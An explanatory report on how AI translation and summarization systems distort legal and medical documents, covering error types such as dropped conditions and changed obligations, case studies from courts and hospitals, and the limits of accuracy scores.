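# How AI Translation and Summarization Distort Legal, Medical and Scientific Documents

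## What restating an authoritative document involves

An authoritative document is a text whose exact wording has consequences, such as a statute, a judgment, a hospital's treatment instructions or a report of medical research. People increasingly read such documents in translations, summaries or plain-language rewrites produced by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each of these versions is a restatement, and the original document is its source text. Restatements help people read texts that are in a foreign language, too long or too technical for them. But the source text's wording is still the one that counts, and someone who sees only the restatement cannot tell where the two differ.

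Legislation shows most plainly how much a single word can matter. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts bills for the UK government, has published an invented clause about fizzy pineapple drinks. Under the clause, a manufacturer "must" submit a notification within two months of the end of the reporting year. The regulator "may" impose a penalty of up to £2,000, so a penalty is possible but not automatic. The definition of the drinks covers those with artificial pineapple flavouring but excludes any stronger than 1.2% alcohol. A manufacturer uses these few words to decide whether to file a form, and by when. Biel (2026) points out in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* that even minor shifts in meaning can alter rights, duties or the outcome of proceedings.

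A discharge sheet tells a patient going home from hospital which tablets to take, how many, what to avoid and which symptoms mean going back. The patient acts on it alone, often within hours, so no nurse is there to catch the error if a translation or summary changes "once a day" to "twice a day".

The report of a clinical trial, an experiment that compares treatments in groups of patients, is typically read by doctors and the committees that write treatment guidelines. They want to know whether the result applies to their patients. To judge that, they need the report's qualifications, such as the participants' age and illness, the dose, the length of follow-up, and wording like "may" or "was associated with". A translation or summary that drops these makes a broader or stronger claim than the report does.

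### What each kind of restatement should preserve

A translation should carry over all of the content. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, describe its goal as twofold: to preserve the meaning of the source text and to read naturally in the new language. Legal texts make the first half unusually hard. Legal terms take their meaning from a particular legal system, Biel notes, so the other language may have no word for the same thing. (Whether a translation has any legal force of its own is a separate matter, which the law on language versions settles.)

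A paraphrase stays in the same language and should keep all of the original's content, changing only the words. But lawyers commonly presume that different words in a statute refer to different things, so a paraphrase that alternates between "tenant", "renter" and "occupant" for variety can suggest three classes of people where the statute has one.

Simplification aims to make a document easier to read while keeping its content. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, in which simplifying a text risks losing nuances that matter to lawyers. Words are often difficult because their meanings are narrow, and easier substitutes tend to be broader.

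An omission is content in the source text that the restatement lacks. Omissions are errors in a translation, but a summary is meant to leave things out, so the test for a summary is whether the missing parts change the meaning of the parts that remain. Corbo separates extractive summaries, which copy passages from the document, from abstractive ones, which the system writes in new wording. Abstractive summaries are usually more coherent but can contain invented material. An extractive summary can also mislead the reader if it copies a rule accurately but leaves out the exception in the next paragraph.

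Everyday use mixes these tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot in Portuguese what an English court letter means gets a translation, a summary and a simplification in one answer, and cannot tell which step dropped a detail.

### How the systems write

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network trained specifically to translate text from one language into another. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose. Both produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

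Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, sets out the mechanics. An NMT system learns from collections of paired sentences, among them the proceedings of the European Parliament and European Union legislation. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context. Another part, the decoder, writes the translation. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, in light of the source sentence and of the words it has already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

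p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source sentence and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the translation. The system cannot try every possible sentence, so it usually keeps only a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step. Stap notes that this search tends to favour short translations. Each further token multiplies the translation's probability by a number no greater than one, which is one reason a phrase can go missing.

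An LLM learns by predicting the next token in huge amounts of general text. It learns to translate from pages where two languages happen to appear side by side, though developers can also train it further on paired sentences. Most LLMs have no separate encoder. They take the user's request and the source text as one sequence of tokens and continue it, which is why a single model can translate, summarize and simplify on request. Neither the training nor this way of generating text guarantees that every condition in the source text reaches the output.

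It is becoming harder to tell which of the two kinds a product uses. Google Cloud offers developers an NMT model for speed and a Gemini-based LLM for quality. Google Translate was an NMT product for years, but Google has announced that its text translation now draws on Gemini, a change that Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* says was announced on December 12, 2025. The change applies at first to users in the United States and India, and to translation between English and nearly 20 languages. An error rate for "Google Translate" therefore means little without a date and a language pair.

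AI translation and summarization systems now both write smoothly, so readers can no longer rely on awkward wording as a sign of errors. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, argue that fluency may no longer distinguish good renderings from poor ones. They add that asking a system for more readable text can make the result less faithful to the source, in summaries and simplifications as well as translations. Biel describes an "illusion of quality" that makes inaccuracies harder to spot.

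Flamich and colleagues use an extreme case to show that natural prose is no evidence of accuracy. A translation system that ignored its input and printed a random passage of genuine English would produce text that read perfectly and translated nothing. They also prove that requiring more natural output, meaning output that is harder to tell from text people wrote in that language, cannot raise the best accuracy any system can reach. A stricter requirement rules out some systems and admits no new ones, so the best accuracy among the remaining systems either stays level or falls. They argue that it will almost always fall as the output approaches perfect naturalness, because the most accurate translations, taken together, will hardly ever match what native writers produce.

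Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. The proof is about a system's output as a whole, and many individual sentences are both accurate and natural.

### One sentence, six distortions

Small edits to an invented rule, "A tenant may not be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' written notice," produce the main kinds of distortion. These include overgeneralization, which makes a claim cover more people, cases or times than the source text supports, and certainty distortion, which makes a claim sound more or less certain than it does in the source.

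| Distortion | Altered sentence | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | A *lodger* may not be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' written notice. | A tenant concludes that the rule protects someone else. |
| Omission | A tenant may not be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' notice. | A tenant takes a phone call for valid notice and moves out. |
| Addition | A tenant may not be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' written notice *by registered post*. | A tenant ignores a valid letter that came under the door. |
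| Wider scope (overgeneralization) | *Nobody* may be evicted *from a home* unless the *owner* has given 30 days' written notice. | A house guest counts on a month that the rule does not grant. |
| Changed certainty | A tenant *usually* cannot be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' written notice. | A tenant with a sound defence thinks it weak and never raises it. |
| Changed obligation | A tenant *must leave once* the landlord has given 30 days' written notice. | A tenant gives up the home without waiting for a court hearing. |

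All six are grammatical and would pass for housing law. Real housing law shows how little it takes to go wrong.

"Evicted" is hard to translate because eviction in the United States involves several steps. The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Notice Requirements* (2026) describes a notice to vacate, a lawsuit, a hearing at which the tenant can raise defences, a court order, and removal by a law enforcement officer. The CARES Act, a pandemic relief law of 2020, contains a 30-day notice rule for rental housing with federal assistance or a federally backed mortgage. A translator whose language has a separate word for each step has to choose one, and that choice determines which step must wait 30 days in the translation. American judges have disagreed about which step must wait. Most courts that have ruled on the matter hold that the landlord must let the 30 days pass before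 suing, but the Virginia Court of Appeals held that the landlord may sue earlier, provided the court does not issue its summons before the period ends.

The scope of the 30-day rule has caused as much trouble. The subsection containing the rule mentions neither unpaid rent nor an end date. Most courts nevertheless limit it to cases about unpaid rent, because it refers to a neighbouring subsection that has that limit. The Iowa Supreme Court limited it further, to rent defaults during a 120-day period in 2020. In *Westminster Apts. LLC v Deetjen* (2025), a Brooklyn tenant whose landlord alleged a nuisance asked for the case to be dismissed because the tenant had received only 10 days' notice. The Civil Court of the City of New York refused, holding that the 30-day rule covers only cases about unpaid rent. Someone reading a flawless translation of that subsection alone could easily have made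 the tenant's mistake. A restatement that makes a disputed phrase clearer can also mislead, because it adopts one interpretation without disclosing the dispute.

Swapping "must" and "may" changes whether someone has a choice. Department of Justice Canada's *Expressing Permission, Powers or Rights* reserves "may" for permissions, powers and rights, while the companion note *Expressing Obligations and Prohibitions* prescribes "must" for duties. In common usage, however, "may not" and "must not" both forbid. The department tells its drafters to avoid "may not", citing the drafting authority Elmer Driedger's warning that readers cannot always tell whether the phrase merely makes an exception to a permission or imposes a ban that carries penalties. The *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual*, by contrast, lists "may not" among the conventional modern forms.

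So the tenant sentence is ordinary legal English that a Canadian federal drafter would probably rewrite. A system restating it could also turn the ban into a prediction, because "may not" can mean "might not" in everyday English. Other languages have misleading phrases too, such as the German "muss nicht", which looks like "must not" but means "does not have to".

### Faithfulness and truth

A restatement is faithful if its source text supports everything in it, whether or not the source text is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for AI summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that says "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. A faithful restatement of a false source is more dangerous. If a doctor has typed the wrong dose on a discharge sheet, a faithful translation gives the patient the same wrong dose.

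*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unfaithful output from factually incorrect output. An AI's output is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not provide enough evidence for. It is factually incorrect if a claim contradicts the reference text, or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. These definitions were written for question answering, where the reference answers are assumed to be correct. That assumption fails for the mistaken discharge sheet, but the definition of faithfulness applies to restatements without change.

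A statement can lack support in a document without contradicting it. For example, "A tenant may be evicted after 14 days' notice" contradicts the tenant rule, while "The notice must give a reason" goes beyond the rule and could be true under another section of the same statute. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) made a similar distinction between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which distort information in the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it.

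*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) objects to counting unsupported additions as errors, because a check against the source alone lumps together the context that a human writer adds on purpose and the details that a model makes up. The objection is fair for news summaries but weaker for a statute or a prescription, where the reader needs to know which words come from the document. A helpful remark about another section belongs in a note marked as such, because a tenant may otherwise quote it to a judge as the text of the rule.

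### How many errors, and how bad

The number of errors in a translation is a poor measure of the harm they do. A tenant can still understand the law correctly from a translation of the tenant rule with three misspellings and a missing article. The version with "must leave once" has only one error, but it can lead the tenant to lose their home. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) sorts its sample errors by type and by whether they have any impact. It lists "Take it to the third floor", as a translation of the Spanish "Subí al tercer piso" ("I went up to the third floor"), among errors of meaning without impact. The same error could matter on a delivery note, where it could send a parcel to the wrong floor.

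The severity of an error thus depends on how the reader uses the text as well as on the wording. The missing "written" matters a good deal to a tenant who has only had a phone call, but not to one who already has a letter. Some scoring methods therefore grade each error by severity as well as counting it, which requires the grader to have a reader in mind.

The frequency of errors also depends on whether they are counted by sentence or by document. If one sentence in a hundred contains a serious error and the errors fall independently, a 50-sentence lease has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of containing at least one. The document rate is the relevant one for a tenant, who signs the whole lease.

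## How machine translation changes the meaning of legal texts

Judges, court staff and researchers have found much the same kinds of errors in machine-translated legal texts across several languages. Absurd errors tend to do little harm because readers notice them, but a plausible error can end up in a court form or contract.

### Ordinary words with legal meanings

Many judgments of India's Supreme Court open with the words "leave granted". The phrase means that the court has agreed to hear a special leave petition as a full appeal. When Justice K. V. Viswanathan read an AI translation of his first judgment for the court, the Hindi began "chutti swikriti", or "holiday approved". He described the error at an arbitration conference in Gujarat, according to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026).

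Versions of the story go back to 2024. Bar and Bench's *Flip side of AI translation* gives the Hindi as "chutti sweekaar". ThePrint's *Nearly 37,000 SC judgements since 1947 translated in Hindi* (2024), a news agency report, quotes then Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud as saying it was "avkash prapt hua", roughly "time off received". The wordings differ, so either the error happened more than once or the judges were quoting from memory. Their accounts are good evidence that the error happened, but they don't show how often.

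The frequency matters because the court translates on a large scale. It had Hindi versions of nearly 37,000 judgments by September 2024, and the Indian government's Press Information Bureau reports that AI tools are translating its judgments into 18 languages. Chandrachud said people review the final translations. *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), written at the court's research centre, suggests that anyone who uses an AI translation of a legal text should have a duty to verify it, personally or through a qualified translator.

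The translation system probably made this error because the noun "leave" usually means time off in everyday writing, and a two-word sentence provides very little context to suggest another meaning.

Machine translation also makes errors in longer sentences. Cristina Llop, a legal expert in the United States, reviewed live machine translations of exchanges between legal service providers' staff and the people they serve. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice*, which summarizes a talk Llop gave in February 2025, "trial" often came out as "test" and "due date" as a baby's expected birth date. A charge of battery became a load of batteries. "Warrant" often came out as "court order", which is probably the worst of these errors because it looks correct. A warrant can authorize the police to arrest someone, while a court order may only require a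 missing document, so the reader has no reason to hurry. Llop's examples come without counts, so they don't show how common these errors are.

In *When machines meet gavel*, Elsayed (2025) found similar errors in the Arabic machine translation of a half-hour speech to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). A legal adviser to Egypt's foreign minister gave the speech in February 2024, about Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. YouTube's speech recognition turned it into English captions, and Google's NMT system translated the captions into Arabic. The speaker's "august court", meaning a dignified one, became a court of the month of August, perhaps because the captions had a capital A. "Distinguished members of the Court" became members of a board of directors. The ICJ's refusal to "second guess" a decision of the UN General Assembly became a refusal to make a second guess at it.

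Llop found that using a glossary to force a single translation of each legal term fixes some sentences and breaks others. An entry that turned "address" into "mailing address" also applied when a clerk asked, "What issue do you want to address?" An entry for "will" as a legal document interfered with "I will send you this form". Llop's team then trained a customized translation model on more than 8,000 pairs of legal texts from official sources. The translations improved, but the model overused legal phrasing and produced "petition" where the right word was "form".

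### Concepts with no counterpart

A glossary also requires someone to have decided which word is right. Where the other language has several near equivalents for a legal term, or none, an institution has to choose a translation and publish it. Hong Kong did this on a large scale because it kept English common law after its return to China in 1997 and gives English and Chinese equal status. Its Department of Justice maintains glossaries of Chinese equivalents for common law terms.

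*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) describes a system for translating Hong Kong judgments that is built around those glossaries. It divides the work among seven agents, each an LLM with its own instructions. One splits the judgment into sentences and coordinates the other agents, one looks up legal terms, and one translates. The other four review the draft for meaning, terminology, citations and style, and send it back for up to three rounds of correction. The agents have to distinguish, for instance, "consideration" in contract law (what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise) from the word's everyday sense. When Xuan and Kit removed the glossaries from a version running on the model Qwen-14B, its score on xCOMET-XL, an automatic quality metric, fell from 81.86 to 77.11 out of 100. So training alone had not made the model reliable on Hong Kong's official terms.

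Machine translation can merge two legal concepts into one when nothing enforces the official terms. The Egyptian speaker told the ICJ that in 1967 international law recognized "neither preemptive nor preventive self-defense". Preemptive force responds to an imminent attack, while preventive force responds to a more distant threat. The machine used the same Arabic word for both, so the translated sentence rules out "preventive or preventive" self-defence. "Siege and blockade" likewise became "siege and siege". Elsayed treats both errors as clumsy repetition, a fluency problem, but the first removes a distinction that the legal argument depends on. The system also left the Latin maxim *ex injuria jus non oritur* (no right arises from a wrong) untranslated, but this did little damage because the speaker went on to explain it.

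Sometimes a translation system chooses the wrong term even though a good equivalent exists. *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Human vs. AI Translation* (Altakhaineh, Alghathian and Jarrah, 2025) found that GPT-4 had translated "heirs and assigns" into Arabic as "heirs and guardians". Assigns are people to whom someone has transferred a right or property, while guardians look after someone else's interests, so the Arabic clause refers to people the English one doesn't mention.

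### One term, several translations

A translation can mislead as a whole even when every sentence is correct. In the ICJ speech, "advisory opinion" mostly became *fatwa*, the usual term in the UN's Arabic documents, but in one place it became *ra'y istishari*, literally "consultative opinion". The UN's terminology database accepts both terms, but a reader who sees them in one speech may wonder whether the court issues two kinds of document. The speaker also used "the wall opinion" to mean the ICJ's advisory opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. In the Arabic, this is the *fatwa* on the wall in one sentence and something closer to "the wall's opinion" in another, which suggests that the opinion belongs to the wall.

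Translating the same term in different ways is more serious in a statute or contract, because lawyers may read a difference in meaning into it, as they might with "tenant" and "renter". This happens easily when a system translates each sentence separately and keeps no record of the words it used before. Xuan and Kit's system keeps such a record. When they removed it, the Qwen-14B version's score fell from 81.86 to 79.38, about half the drop caused by removing the glossaries.

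According to Biel, professional translators name inconsistent or unsuitable terminology as one of the main weaknesses of machine translation in legal work. Biel finds the evidence on LLMs divided. Bajčić and Golenko (2024) warn that LLMs may vary their terms because they generate text by probability, whereas Briva-Iglesias and colleagues (2024) found LLMs more consistent than NMT systems. Both could be true, since an LLM that receives a whole contract at once has its earlier wording as context, which helps, but it won't necessarily repeat that wording.

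In a large 2022 test, Stefaniak evaluated eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation service, across the EU's 24 official languages. According to Biel's summary, its success with legal terminology varied widely by language pair, type of legal text and nature of the term. The results are out of date as a measure of eTranslation, which now lets users upload their own glossaries, but they are still a good reason to distrust any error rate averaged across languages.

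### Lost conditions, negations and duties

Contracts depend on short qualifying phrases, but sentences usually read more smoothly without them. Altakhaineh and colleagues compared GPT-4's Arabic translation of 20,000 words of English contracts and agreements with translations by translators approved by Jordanian courts. One clause limited liability for indirect damages, "including but not limited to loss of profits". GPT-4 translated this phrase as "including loss of profits", so a party seeking damages could argue that the limit covers little besides lost profits.

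Another clause excused a party that could not perform because of circumstances "beyond its reasonable control" from damages "resulting from such failure". GPT-4's Arabic translation dropped "reasonable", and Altakhaineh and colleagues point out that this word defines the scope of the excuse. Without it, the excuse is arguably harder to invoke. The translation also dropped "resulting from such failure", which they do not mention. Read literally, the Arabic releases the party from liability for any damages at all.

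GPT-4's Arabic translation changed duties and permissions more subtly. In the contract, two parties "undertake" not to disclose information, but in GPT-4's version they merely promise not to. Where the contract says that either party "may" end it, the court-approved translation uses *yajuz* ("it is permitted"), while GPT-4 uses *yumkin* ("it is possible"). An Arabic-speaking judge would probably understand both, but only *yajuz* plainly grants a right.

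The comparison has weak points. One of the three authors graded all the translations, and the court-approved versions served as the benchmark, so the human translations were almost certain to come out ahead. The article reports no error counts. Some of the differences, such as a plainer phrase for "governed by", change the tone more than the meaning. The omissions are stronger evidence because anyone who reads both languages can confirm them.

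People fear a lost "not" more than any other translation error, and speech makes it more likely. In Spanish, "No, soy culpable" means "No, I am guilty", while "No soy culpable" means "I am not guilty". People do not dictate commas, so speech translation systems must infer them from pauses. Stanford Legal Design Lab lists this confusion among the dangers of voice translation in legal offices.

A translation can also lose a prohibition while keeping every negative word. The Egyptian speaker argued that Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits forcible transfers and also prohibits any measure by which an occupying power encourages its own population to move into the occupied territory. The Arabic translation adds a pronoun that makes the second "prohibits" refer back to the transfers. The translated sentence therefore bans the transfers twice and leaves the speaker's point, the ban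 on encouraging settlement, without a verb.

### Who did what to whom

Spanish often leaves out the subject of a verb. "Me maltrata" means that someone mistreats me, but doesn't specify whether that person is a man or a woman. English requires a subject, and the machine translations that Llop reviewed defaulted to "He mistreats me". In a domestic violence case, this adds a fact the speaker never stated to the evidence. The Spanish "su" can mean "your", "his", "her" or "their", so mistranslations left readers unsure who owned a property or who had to file a document. In some restraining order cases, it was unclear who was accusing whom.

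Llop's customized model still made such errors. If one message mentioned "my wife" and the next gave no gender, the translation could switch to "he". A human translator working from the same Spanish can look back at the earlier message, ask, or add a note. A reader who sees only "he" can't tell that the Spanish didn't specify a gender. Llop describes the result as parallel conversations, in which staff and clients each believed they were exchanging information while the staff missed key facts.

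Translation into Arabic can cause similar confusion in a formal document. In a power of attorney, the "principal" authorizes an "agent" to act for them. In the English text that Altakhaineh and colleagues used, the principal grants the agent "full authority" in "all legal matters". GPT-4's Arabic translation omits the words for principal, agent, "full" and "all". The researchers translate it back into English as "grants the other person the right to act on their behalf". But Arabic often puts the subject straight after the verb, and ordinary writing omits the vowel endings that would distinguish subject from object. The sentence can therefore be read at least as easily as "the other person grants the right", which makes the agent the one giving authority.

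No one knows how often translation systems swap the parties in a case. Xuan and Kit evidently consider it a risk, because they instruct their reviewing agent to check whether plaintiff and defendant have been switched, and their sample correction concerns an appellant who has become the respondent. But their results do not separate these reversals from other errors. It makes sense to check the parties' names and roles first when translating a judgment, because a swap affects every sentence that follows.

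### What the tests found

Twenty-seven professional translators helped compare DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4 on government legal documents translated from English into Spanish. They translated texts themselves, corrected machine output and graded quality with an adapted version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained readers mark each error by type and severity. GPT-4 scored higher overall than DeepL or Google Translate. Machine translations that a professional had corrected scored about the same as purely human ones.

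That ranking does not hold for every language. Ding (2024), as summarized by Altakhaineh and colleagues, compared ChatGPT with four NMT systems on legal texts in English and Chinese. All five performed satisfactorily from Chinese into English, but none reached an acceptable standard from English into Chinese. In that direction, the NMT systems did better overall than ChatGPT, which made more frequent and more severe errors.

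In the largest of the recent tests, Xuan and Kit assembled 344 judgments of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal with their professional translations (11,099 sentence pairs) and used them to test 13 LLMs. GPT-4o scored 69.42 on xCOMET-XL when it translated alone and 85.12 when it was used for all seven roles in their system. ChatLaw-13B, a model built for legal work, scored lowest, with 58.50 alone and 76.26 in the system. Xuan and Kit suggest that the legal models started from weaker general models, and that further training on legal texts may not have made up the difference.

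Ten certified legal translators then graded three Chinese versions of one judgment, divided into 200 paragraphs. The seven-agent system scored highest for accuracy, ahead of the official human translation, which scored better on coherence and style. The result is striking for a system with no human involved, but it comes from a single judgment. The judgments and their official translations had also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The system still made substantive errors. For example, it added "some" before "anti-China forces", which was marked as a change of meaning in the evaluation.

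All of these tests used models older than the ones people use now. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and even the newest model in the Hong Kong comparison came out in early 2025. The models in use in late 2026 are much more capable and probably make fewer crude errors, such as the one with the month of August. The older scores don't show whether newer models also keep "reasonable" and "not limited to" in their translations. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) examines a newer approach, in which a model works through structured reasoning before translating a legal text. It cautions that spelling out these steps does not necessarily mean the model is genuinely reasoning.

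### Why one accuracy figure means little

Elsayed scores the Arabic version of the ICJ speech at 99.2% for terminology, 98.8% for accuracy and 99.2% for fluency, and calls this an outstanding performance. Elsayed also lists 17 errors in the 3,553-word speech. Four are critical, which Elsayed defines as defeating the purpose of the translation or risking serious harm. One of these turned *jus in bello*, the law on how armies may fight, into "Bello's law" in the passage where Egypt told the court which rules Israel had broken.

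The percentages are high because of the formula, which deducts 10 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one, then divides the total by the number of words. In a text of this length, a critical error lowers the score by less than 0.3 of a percentage point, and a translation with 35 critical errors and no others would still score 90%. Splitting the errors among three separate scores raises the percentages further, since counting all 17 together gives 97.4%.

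The figure also depends on which errors the grader noticed. The speaker listed several bodies of law and said "it is against this legal framework" that one must assess Israel's policies, meaning that the policies should be judged by that framework. The Arabic says that something "conflicts with this legal framework" and then, separately, that one must assess the policies. Elsayed marks this sentence down for a different word but not for "against". The analysis also doesn't count an error where the captions have "Force transfers", presumably for "forcible transfers", and the Arabic has transfers of force. Adding another grader might well have raised the total above 17. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that translation evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, so two careful teams can publish different figures for the same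 text.

Automatic metrics avoid the variation between graders, but people often misread their scores. GPT-4o's score of 69.42 in Hong Kong is an estimate by a neural network trained on human ratings, not the percentage of sentences it translated correctly. Such scores are useful mainly for ranking systems on the same texts. *Reasoning Before Translation* compared several of these metrics with the ratings of a legal expert, who scored 240 translations from 1 to 10. COMET agreed most closely with the expert, but one person's ratings are limited evidence that a metric can judge legal meaning.

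Accuracy percentages are still reported without these details. ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages* reported that officials were testing the Indian court's tools for "at least 90 per cent accuracy". That could mean nine words in ten, nine sentences in ten or a score like Elsayed's, which are very different standards. Other figures measure a different task. Biel cites a finding that leading LLMs invented legal authorities in 58% to 88% of tested cases, which is highly relevant to asking a chatbot for precedents but has almost no bearing on translating a lease. Buyers should disregard a translation vendor's advertised accuracy rate unless the vendor states the languages, the type of document, the version of the system and what counted as an error.

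## How often translated medical instructions contain harmful errors

Tests of translated discharge instructions come closer to measuring harm than the legal tests, because the graders usually judge what each error could do to a patient. The results vary widely. Reviewers at a Boston hospital found no unacceptable translations among 100 Spanish documents, while graders in Seattle found errors that could delay care or cause worse harm in 33 of 34 Somali documents. Language explains much of this gap, but the translation system, the text and the graders also contribute.

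### The Seattle test

The most detailed figures come from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, studied 34 sets of instructions, ranging from 76 to 1,177 words, that the hospital gave to families between May 2023 and May 2024. Doctors wrote six of them from scratch and built nearly all the others from templates. Professional translators and an AI tool each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the hospital's four main languages after English.

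The tool was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, an NMT system. The hospital had also considered an LLM, but its language staff preferred the NMT output in a small trial, and its informatics leaders feared that an LLM would fabricate content. The team then trained the tool on the hospital's translated leaflets, including 1,917 in Spanish. Only the Vietnamese output improved, so the team used the standard version for the other languages. Microsoft did not offer this extra training for Somali.

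Martos and colleagues divided the documents into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators who had not worked on the documents then scored each section without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. They rated the severity of errors from 1 to 5, where 1 meant harm to the patient, 2 meant impaired care and 3 meant delayed care. The researchers called errors scored 1 to 3 clinically impactful. When a translator could not tell whether an error mattered medically, two paediatricians decided.

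One instruction tells parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding. The translation called it a "test tube". Another tells a child who feels unwell to take rescue and controller medicines to keep from getting worse. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out the medicines. Both errors scored 1. A third translation changed "changes in sensation" after surgery to "changes in poetry". That error scored 2, although a reader would probably notice that something was wrong. Martos and colleagues do not say whether humans or machines made these errors.

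The threshold for counting an error as clinically impactful is debatable in some cases. In one translation, "lethargy", listed as a reason to call the doctor, became "excessive sleeping". This error scored 4, meaning its effect on care was unclear, so it was not counted as clinically impactful. But a parent might welcome a sick baby's long sleep and not recognize it as a warning sign.

In Spanish, machine and professional translations each had clinically impactful errors in 7% of sections. The rates for machine and professional translations were 41% and 14% in Vietnamese, 52% and 20% in Chinese, and 92% and 13% in Somali.

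The professional translators' error rates are high enough to matter in their own right. They also show why a machine's error rate should be compared with a human one, since a strict grader will find fault with both. The same person graded the human and machine versions of each instruction, which makes the comparison within a language fairly solid. Different people graded each language, however, so the difference between the professionals' 20% in Chinese and 7% in Spanish may partly reflect stricter grading in Chinese. Graders may also have recognized the machine translations by their clumsy wording. Nobody tracked what happened to the families afterward, so "clinically impactful" is a prediction of harm.

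### From a section to a whole document

As with a lease, the rate that matters to a family is the one for the whole document. The Seattle documents had 148 ÷ 34, or about 4.35, sections each on average. The machine made clinically impactful errors in 10 of the 148 Spanish sections. If errors struck sections independently, the chance that an average document contained at least one would be:

1 − (138/148)^4.35 ≈ 26%

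Martos and colleagues found harmful errors in 8 of the 34 machine-translated Spanish documents, or 23.5%. The percentages for every language and both kinds of translator are below.

| Translation | Sections with a clinically impactful error | Documents expected to contain one, if errors were independent | Documents that contained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, AI | 10 (7%) | 26% | 8 (23.5%) |
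| Spanish, professional | 10 (7%) | 26% | 4 (11.8%) |
| Vietnamese, AI | 60 (41%) | 90% | 28 (82.4%) |
| Vietnamese, professional | 20 (14%) | 47% | 13 (38.2%) |
| Chinese, AI | 77 (52%) | 96% | 30 (88.2%) |
| Chinese, professional | 29 (20%) | 61% | 20 (58.8%) |
| Somali, AI | 136 (92%) | over 99% | 33 (97.1%) |
| Somali, professional | 19 (13%) | 45% | 11 (32.4%) |

The true figure is below the expected one in every row, mainly because errors cluster, so the same number of flawed sections affects fewer documents. A document full of unusual terms can have errors in several sections, and a single mistranslated word can recur throughout it, while a simple document may have no errors. The clearest example is the professionals' Spanish translations, where all ten flawed sections were in four documents.

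Differences in document length also make the formula overstate the risk somewhat, even if errors are independent. The formula treats every document as average in length, but a document of 1,177 words has many more sections than one of 76, so it can contain several errors and still count as only one bad document.

The Spanish results are also less reassuring when counted by document. Errors affected eight of the machine-translated documents and four of the professionally translated ones. With only 34 documents, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22), but the study is too small to establish that the two are equally safe for Spanish-speaking families. In Chinese, even the professional translations contained a clinically impactful error in more than half of the documents.

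### Why other tests found fewer errors

The Boston study is the most favourable to AI. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's LLM Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate 100 randomly chosen free-text instructions written by emergency doctors. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters rated the translations from 1 to 5, and any score of 3 or lower led to a further review. This happened once, when a rater objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The review found that the term was acceptable and that Spanish speakers from different regions use different words.

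Finding no unacceptable translations in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, far below the 23.5% of Spanish documents in Seattle. Part of the difference is probably due to the translation system, because Carreras Tartak and colleagues used an LLM and refined its instructions on batches of the hospital's own documents before the test. But they had no human translations for comparison, so the average severity score of 5.0 out of 5 could mean that the translations were nearly perfect or that the reviewers were lenient.

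*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a conference abstract from May 2026, is harder to reconcile with the Seattle findings. It covers 53 real instructions, with spelling mistakes left in, translated into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Professional interpreters, who did not know the source of each translation, often mistook machine output for human work. In Chinese, both Google Translate and GPT-4o were "non-inferior" to professionals on every measure, meaning any shortfall was within a margin set in advance. Machine and human translations did not differ significantly in their rate of clinically significant errors.

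That margin was half a point on a five-point scale, whereas Martos and colleagues allowed only 0.2. The looser standard does not explain the disagreement, because the Seattle machine translations scored 0.95 points below the professional ones for meaning in Chinese and would have failed either test. The distinction between NMT and LLMs does not obviously explain it either, since Google Translate also did well. The remaining possible explanations are the product, the documents, the quality of the human translations and the graders, and the published results are not enough to distinguish among them.

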